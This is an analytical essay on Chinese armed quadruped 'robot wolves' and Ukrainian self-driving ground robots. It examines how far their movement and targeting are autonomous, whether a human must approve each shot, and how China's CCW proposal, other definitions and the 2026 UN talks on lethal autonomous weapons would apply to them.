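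Some robots in Ukraine now drive themselves. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reported that one covered almost 20 kilometres without anyone steering, which left its crew free to watch for mines and drones. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, described a longer operation that the maker, Tencore, calls a world first. Three weeks earlier, the company had said only "maybe" about its first combat mission. A self-driving robot should be able to keep moving when jamming cuts its radio link. But soldiers had scanned the 20-kilometre route beforehand, and troops attacking an enemy-held street will rarely be able to do that.

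### Wheels, tracks and legs

Most combat robots use wheels or tracks because these support weight without using power. A legged robot holds itself up with motors in its joints, which use power even when it stands still. Lu and colleagues found that the amount of ammunition on board directly affects the load on each joint, even before the gun fires. A larger battery allows a longer patrol but adds weight that the legs must carry.

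Singleton and colleagues say the wolves can carry about 20 kilograms, similar to Ukraine's ground robots. That can't be true of the Ukrainian robots that evacuate the wounded, since an adult weighs three or four times as much. Moving a tonne of supplies takes 50 trips at 20 kilograms each, compared with ten for a vehicle that carries 100 kilograms.

Legs help on broken ground, especially rubble, where a robot may have to step over gaps. Xu's team argued that wheeled and tracked designs are inadequate for city fighting, which demands climbing and leaping, while a legged robot can place each foot separately. This overstates the case against tracks, because tracked bomb-disposal robots have climbed stairs for decades. NORINCO's wheeled "wolf den" carrier reflects the trade-off between legs and wheels.

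### Are the wolves worth having?

The case for the wolves is strongest when troops must enter a defended building, because a robot that goes in first and draws fire may save a soldier's life. Dennis Hong, a robotics engineer at UCLA, told Baptista that a robot can become expendable if losing it avoids a human death. Chinese commentary cited in the FDD memo describes two wolves advancing while a third stays in reserve, so the group can continue after losing one.

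Baptista describes an August 2025 study from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which six robots help troops clear a building room by room. The researchers assumed equipment that they expected to become available within five to ten years.

Critics point first to the robots' limited endurance. A carrier vehicle and spare batteries are a reasonable solution, but Singleton and colleagues note that losing one charging vehicle could sideline a whole pack. Noise is a serious fault in a scout, but it matters less in a robot meant to draw fire.

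Jamming is harder to counter. According to the memo, Chinese developers are experimenting with protection against it and with more autonomous modes, but the article it cites is from 2018, six years before the Zhuhai demonstration. Self-driving solves only part of the problem, because a wolf that loses its link can keep walking but can't fire as long as a person must approve each shot.

The most serious objection to the wolves is that they are vulnerable to aerial drones, and the attack near Lyman supports it. Supporters can reply that the PLA sends its own drones ahead, and that a robot inside a building is harder to reach from the air. Both points have some merit, but the robot still has to cross the street, where it is exposed. Price therefore matters a great deal. By Martina's figures, Unitree's Go2 costs $1,600, while its larger B series sells for just under $100,000 in the United States.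 An army could afford to lose dozens of wolves to get one squad through a door if each cost close to the lower price. If they cost closer to the higher one, a defender with cheap attack drones would spend less than the attacker lost, even if most of the drones missed.

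## Who decides to fire, and the dispute over lethal autonomy

A robot wolf could walk through a town by itself while a soldier makes every decision to fire. News reports often use "autonomous" for both walking and shooting, so it helps to consider them separately.

| Function | Makers' or Chinese media claims | Displays and drills | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Climbs stairs, crosses most terrain (CSGC) | Robots walk on hills, sand and streets | How often an operator has to step in |
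| Finding a route | Maps its surroundings and plans a path (NORINCO) | Remote control on a beach; one robot on a road that appeared to act autonomously | Whether an operator stood out of frame |
| Following soldiers | Supply robot follows automatically (state media) | Robots keep pace with infantry | Whether they follow by themselves or someone steers |
| Sharing data | Up to 30 linked nodes (probably CSGC) | Video can't show this | What still works under jamming |
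| Recognising a target | Detects and tracks within about 150 metres (Chinese commentary) | No test on camera | Error rate; ability to tell soldiers from civilians |
| Choosing a target | "Autonomous identification and targeting" (CCTV documentary, second-hand) | No test on camera | Whether software or a person picks among targets |
| Firing | A person must give permission (NORINCO) | Robots fire | Whether the weapon can fire without permission |

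The evidence that the robots move autonomously is much better than the evidence that they choose targets autonomously. CSGC's boldest claim, made to Global Times, is that its system allows "dynamic autonomous collaboration" among people, vehicles and robots, but this is too vague to show that the robots choose targets. It could mean that they divide up tasks and reassign them when a robot breaks down, as a commander would, or only that they share maps and pictures.

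Claims about target recognition are equally loose. Singleton and colleagues cite Chinese reports that a Huawei processor, the Ascend 310B, combines the robots' lidar, camera and heat-sensor data to plan routes and assist "engagement decisions". An onboard chip would let the robot analyse images without a radio link, but it isn't evidence of how well the software tells one person from another.

### What the makers say about the trigger

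The Grey Wolf employee's remarks leave it unclear whether a person or the software chooses targets. The employee said that soldiers watch a screen so that the robot shoots only at terrorists, and also told Global Times that the person in control can help the wolves avoid mistakes. Under pure remote control, any mistake in choosing a target would be the operator's. The second remark therefore suggests that the software proposes targets, or even picks them, while a person supervises.

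Supervision can mean that an operator must approve a shot or only that the operator can veto it. An operator who is distracted or too slow prevents the shot under the first arrangement but lets the robot fire under the second. The employee's remark to a reporter fits either arrangement, though it may just have been loosely worded.

According to a Tom's Hardware article relaying a South China Morning Post report on the CCTV documentary *Unmanned Competition*, one soldier can direct a whole pack by voice, with a glove or with a control stick mounted on a rifle. The machines can identify targets themselves, but "it's said" that a person must confirm each strike. The article does not identify who said this and names neither the maker nor the model, so it is poor evidence about CSGC's 2024 pack.

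Zeng Kan's statement that NORINCO's export wolves need human permission to fire is better evidence, because he was a named project manager describing specific products. But he was also trying to sell them, and he did not say whether a buyer could switch off the permission step. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese researchers are aiming for "large-scale full autonomy", in which unmanned forces would achieve their objectives without human intervention. If that is right, the requirement for human confirmation may be temporary.

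### The humanoid "proxy commander"

China Youth Daily's reporter wrote that the humanoid robot at the December 2026 airshow can act as "proxy commander" (代理指挥员), but quoted no engineer or officer in support. The humanoid was shown with NORINCO's wolves, so the claim doesn't extend to the China South Industries wolves shown in 2024.

Footage from a few days earlier suggests the claim is overstated. Матусяк (2026), in *Ползает и повторяет движения человека*, an article for the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, described a CCTV film in which the humanoid drops to one knee and signals to three wolves behind it that the way ahead is safe. Матусяк points out that the gesture doesn't show that the machine had assessed the danger or decided to move the group. In another scene, the humanoid copies the movements of a journalist wearing a control device.

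A NORINCO representative said in the film that the humanoid's sensors let it patrol autonomously, but Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told Global Times that it still needs an operator to get around obstacles. A robot that needs such help is unlikely to be ready to command others. The humanoid carries a communications node, so it may only relay a human commander's orders to the wolves.

### Why human confirmation may not settle the matter

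Even if every wolf waits for permission to fire, a person's control depends on how many robots they are watching. China Youth Daily describes another system at the show, an "unmanned autonomous platoon", in which a dozen or so people control more than a hundred air and ground machines, or roughly eight each. If every machine flagged one possible target a minute, an operator would have at most about seven and a half seconds for each decision.

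The rate of one target a minute is an assumption, and a quiet patrol would produce far fewer targets. But in a street fight, the operator would be looking at a small picture of a target that software had already marked as hostile. People under time pressure tend to accept a machine's suggestion, which psychologists call automation bias.

It is also unclear how much firing one confirmation authorizes. In the Inner Mongolia drill, the wolves fired to suppress defenders, which usually means shooting at a position to keep the people there under cover. One confirmation could then authorize fire on a whole trench for several minutes, including at anyone who entered it after the operator confirmed.

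It is harder to decide what the robot should do when its data link is cut. The designer can make it hold its fire, return, or continue under permission given before the link failed. Holding fire is the safest choice for civilians, but it lets an enemy with a jammer stop the pack from firing. The army therefore has a military reason to give permission in advance, and the robot would use that permission when nobody could see through its camera. A fibre-optic cable, which the humanoid's communications system reportedly supports, would resist radio jamming but could snag in rubble. Zeng's statement doesn't cover what a wolf does when it loses contact.

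### What PLA writing delegates to machines

Singleton and colleagues summarise current PLA thinking as "human-set intent, machine-executed operations". Commanders set the objectives and limits and control escalation, while autonomous systems carry out the tasks, coordinate with each other and reassign units during the fight. An order to clear a building would fit this description even if software picked every target inside, so the phrase is compatible with robot wolves whether or not they must wait for permission to fire.

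The evidence that this is PLA doctrine is also weak. The memo's footnote for the phrase cites a July 2025 article titled "Foreign Militaries Accelerating Intelligent Empowerment of Combat Force Systems", so the phrase may describe other countries' armies. Chinese officers often study foreign practice to copy it, but a description of foreign methods would not show that the PLA has adopted them as doctrine.

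Singleton and colleagues also found that open PLA writing focuses less on how to keep human oversight reliable when machines act fast and communications are poor. This is a judgement about emphasis in public sources, and internal rules on when a wolf may fire could be much more detailed.

### Would China's own proposal ban a robot wolf?

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In a working paper, China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate (UNODA, 2022).

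China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, treats them as cumulative, so a weapon has to meet all five before the ban applies. Here is how a rifle-carrying wolf would fare:

- **Lethality** means a sufficient lethal payload and the means to use it. The wolf meets this with or without human confirmation.
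- **Autonomy** means the absence of human intervention and control. A wolf that waits for permission doesn't meet this, and that alone keeps it outside the ban. Without the permission step, the answer depends on whether a soldier can still intervene by steering or stopping it.
- **Impossibility of termination** means that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts. A wolf with a working link presumably has a stop command. One that keeps fighting after losing its link may not, at least until the battery dies a few hours later.
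- **Indiscriminate effects** means, as *China's position on autonomous weapons* explains, that the device kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets. Even poor target recognition would let the maker argue that the wolf discriminates.
- **Evolution** means that the device learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. The makers claim nothing of the kind for the wolves.

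Under China's own proposal, a wolf that found, chose and shot people without human confirmation would therefore probably still count as acceptable. It would clearly meet the lethality condition for a ban, and might meet the autonomy and termination conditions if it lost its link, but it would probably not meet the other two.

Chinese delegates interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* rejected the charge that the definition is too narrow. They argued that technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That is a good reason to worry about autonomy, but it doesn't explain why a banned weapon must also be unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to evolve, qualities no sensible army would want.

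China's better defence is that "acceptable" weapons would still be regulated. According to the Lieber Institute, China has repeatedly said that weapons must stay under human control, and the acceptable category would require "appropriate" human involvement. Much would depend on what "appropriate" meant in practice, including whether a human had to approve each shot.

### Other definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon much more simply, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. By this definition, a robot wolf is autonomous unless it waits for genuine human approval before firing. The Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would cover a wolf that fires at people by itself, even if it worked perfectly.

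Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants new law to ensure human control over the use of force. Even a robot wolf that needs an operator's permission to fire could fail that standard if the operator had only a few seconds to decide while watching eight screens. Campaigners would have to define how much time and information real control requires, which is harder to write into a treaty than a requirement for an operator's permission.

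Seven European states, including France and Germany, took a position closer in form to China's. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes their proposal to outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and to regulate the rest. A wolf that chose its own targets after an officer sent it into a building might escape this ban too, because the officer belongs to a chain of command. But unlike China's ban, the European one would apply even to weapons that are not indiscriminate and do not evolve.

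The OECD's public monitor applies a looser standard and lists the 2024 wolves as an "AI hazard", meaning they could plausibly cause harm but have not yet done so. An AI system wrote the explanation, and the OECD page carries a disclaimer that it should not be reported as the organisation's official view. Some entries for individual news articles about the same airshow are labelled "incident" instead, though none reports an injury. The listing signals concern about the robots but has no bearing on their legality.

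### The legal and ethical arguments

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. The makers advertise the wolves for streets and stairwells, where civilians are likely to be sheltering. A heat sensor can find a person in a dark room, but whether that person is a fighter may depend on behaviour and context that software interprets poorly. Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until someone shoots at it, while a frightened soldier might fire first. This is a strong argument for robots with strict firing rules, but it hardly applies to a wolf that goes in ahead of the infantry and fires to suppress the enemy.

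The law also forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Surrender is probably the hardest case for a robot wolf that fires without human confirmation. It is difficult even with confirmation, because a person can surrender or be wounded in a second, possibly after an operator has approved the shot. Engineers could train software to recognise raised hands, and a distant operator could see them on camera. But if raised hands always stopped the robot, enemy fighters would learn to fake surrender, and a wounded man lying behind a wall may give no signal at all.

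It is also unclear who would answer for a wrongful killing, and Singleton and colleagues list accountability for machine errors among the unresolved problems. The usual reply is that the commander who sends a weapon into battle is already responsible for it. But criminal liability generally requires a guilty state of mind, and a commander who reasonably trusted faulty software may not have had one. The blame could then fall on an operator who had seven seconds to decide. Another common reply is that a robot's recordings could give investigators better evidence than soldiers' memories, but the army would have to release them.

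The last argument is that autonomous weapons could make states more willing to use force. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the General Assembly's 2025 resolution lists "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among the risks. Singleton and colleagues apply this to Taiwan, arguing that force may look politically easier to Beijing if machines face the danger instead of soldiers. One can reply that armour and long-range missiles also protect the side that uses them, and that keeping soldiers alive is a legitimate aim.

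The argument seems weak for Taiwan at present, since an invasion would put ships full of people at risk before any robot wolf reached a beach. It is more persuasive for a small border clash, where a government might send robots to a place it would hesitate to send troops. Even there, using robots could also make escalation less likely, because a government has less reason to retaliate for a destroyed robot than for a dead soldier.

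### Where the talks stand

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons, and the Secretary-General wanted a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023). That year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of government experts the weaker task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

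Support for negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. An AFP story published by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described the experts' report as "heavily watered-down".

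The CCW's review conference in Geneva that November was supposed to decide the next step. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of one.

Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority had backed completing negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but the instrument no longer had to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

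The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a softened agreement to continue discussions for two more years, and CNA's version of the story (2026) adds that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding. Løvold, who clearly wants a treaty, considers the process non-committal. He is right that the main obstacle is the consensus rule, under which a single state can block the result in 2028 as easily as Russia did in 2026.

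Løvold blames Russia and the United States, not China. But the consensus rule also protects China, because any CCW restriction on its robot wolves would need China's agreement. China (2025) called the convention's role "irreplaceable" in a working paper for the CCW's November 2025 meeting.

The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so one state can't block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. China abstained in 2023, when the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The committee vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, and in October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports.

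The full Assembly votes separately, and on 1 December 2025 it adopted that year's text by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. But Russia had voted against the 2023 text and spent November 2026 resisting negotiations, so the entry may well be wrong, and it is weak evidence that China has moved from abstaining to supporting.

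Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could do that without Russian or American consent, but the resulting treaty would restrict China's robot wolves only if China joined it.
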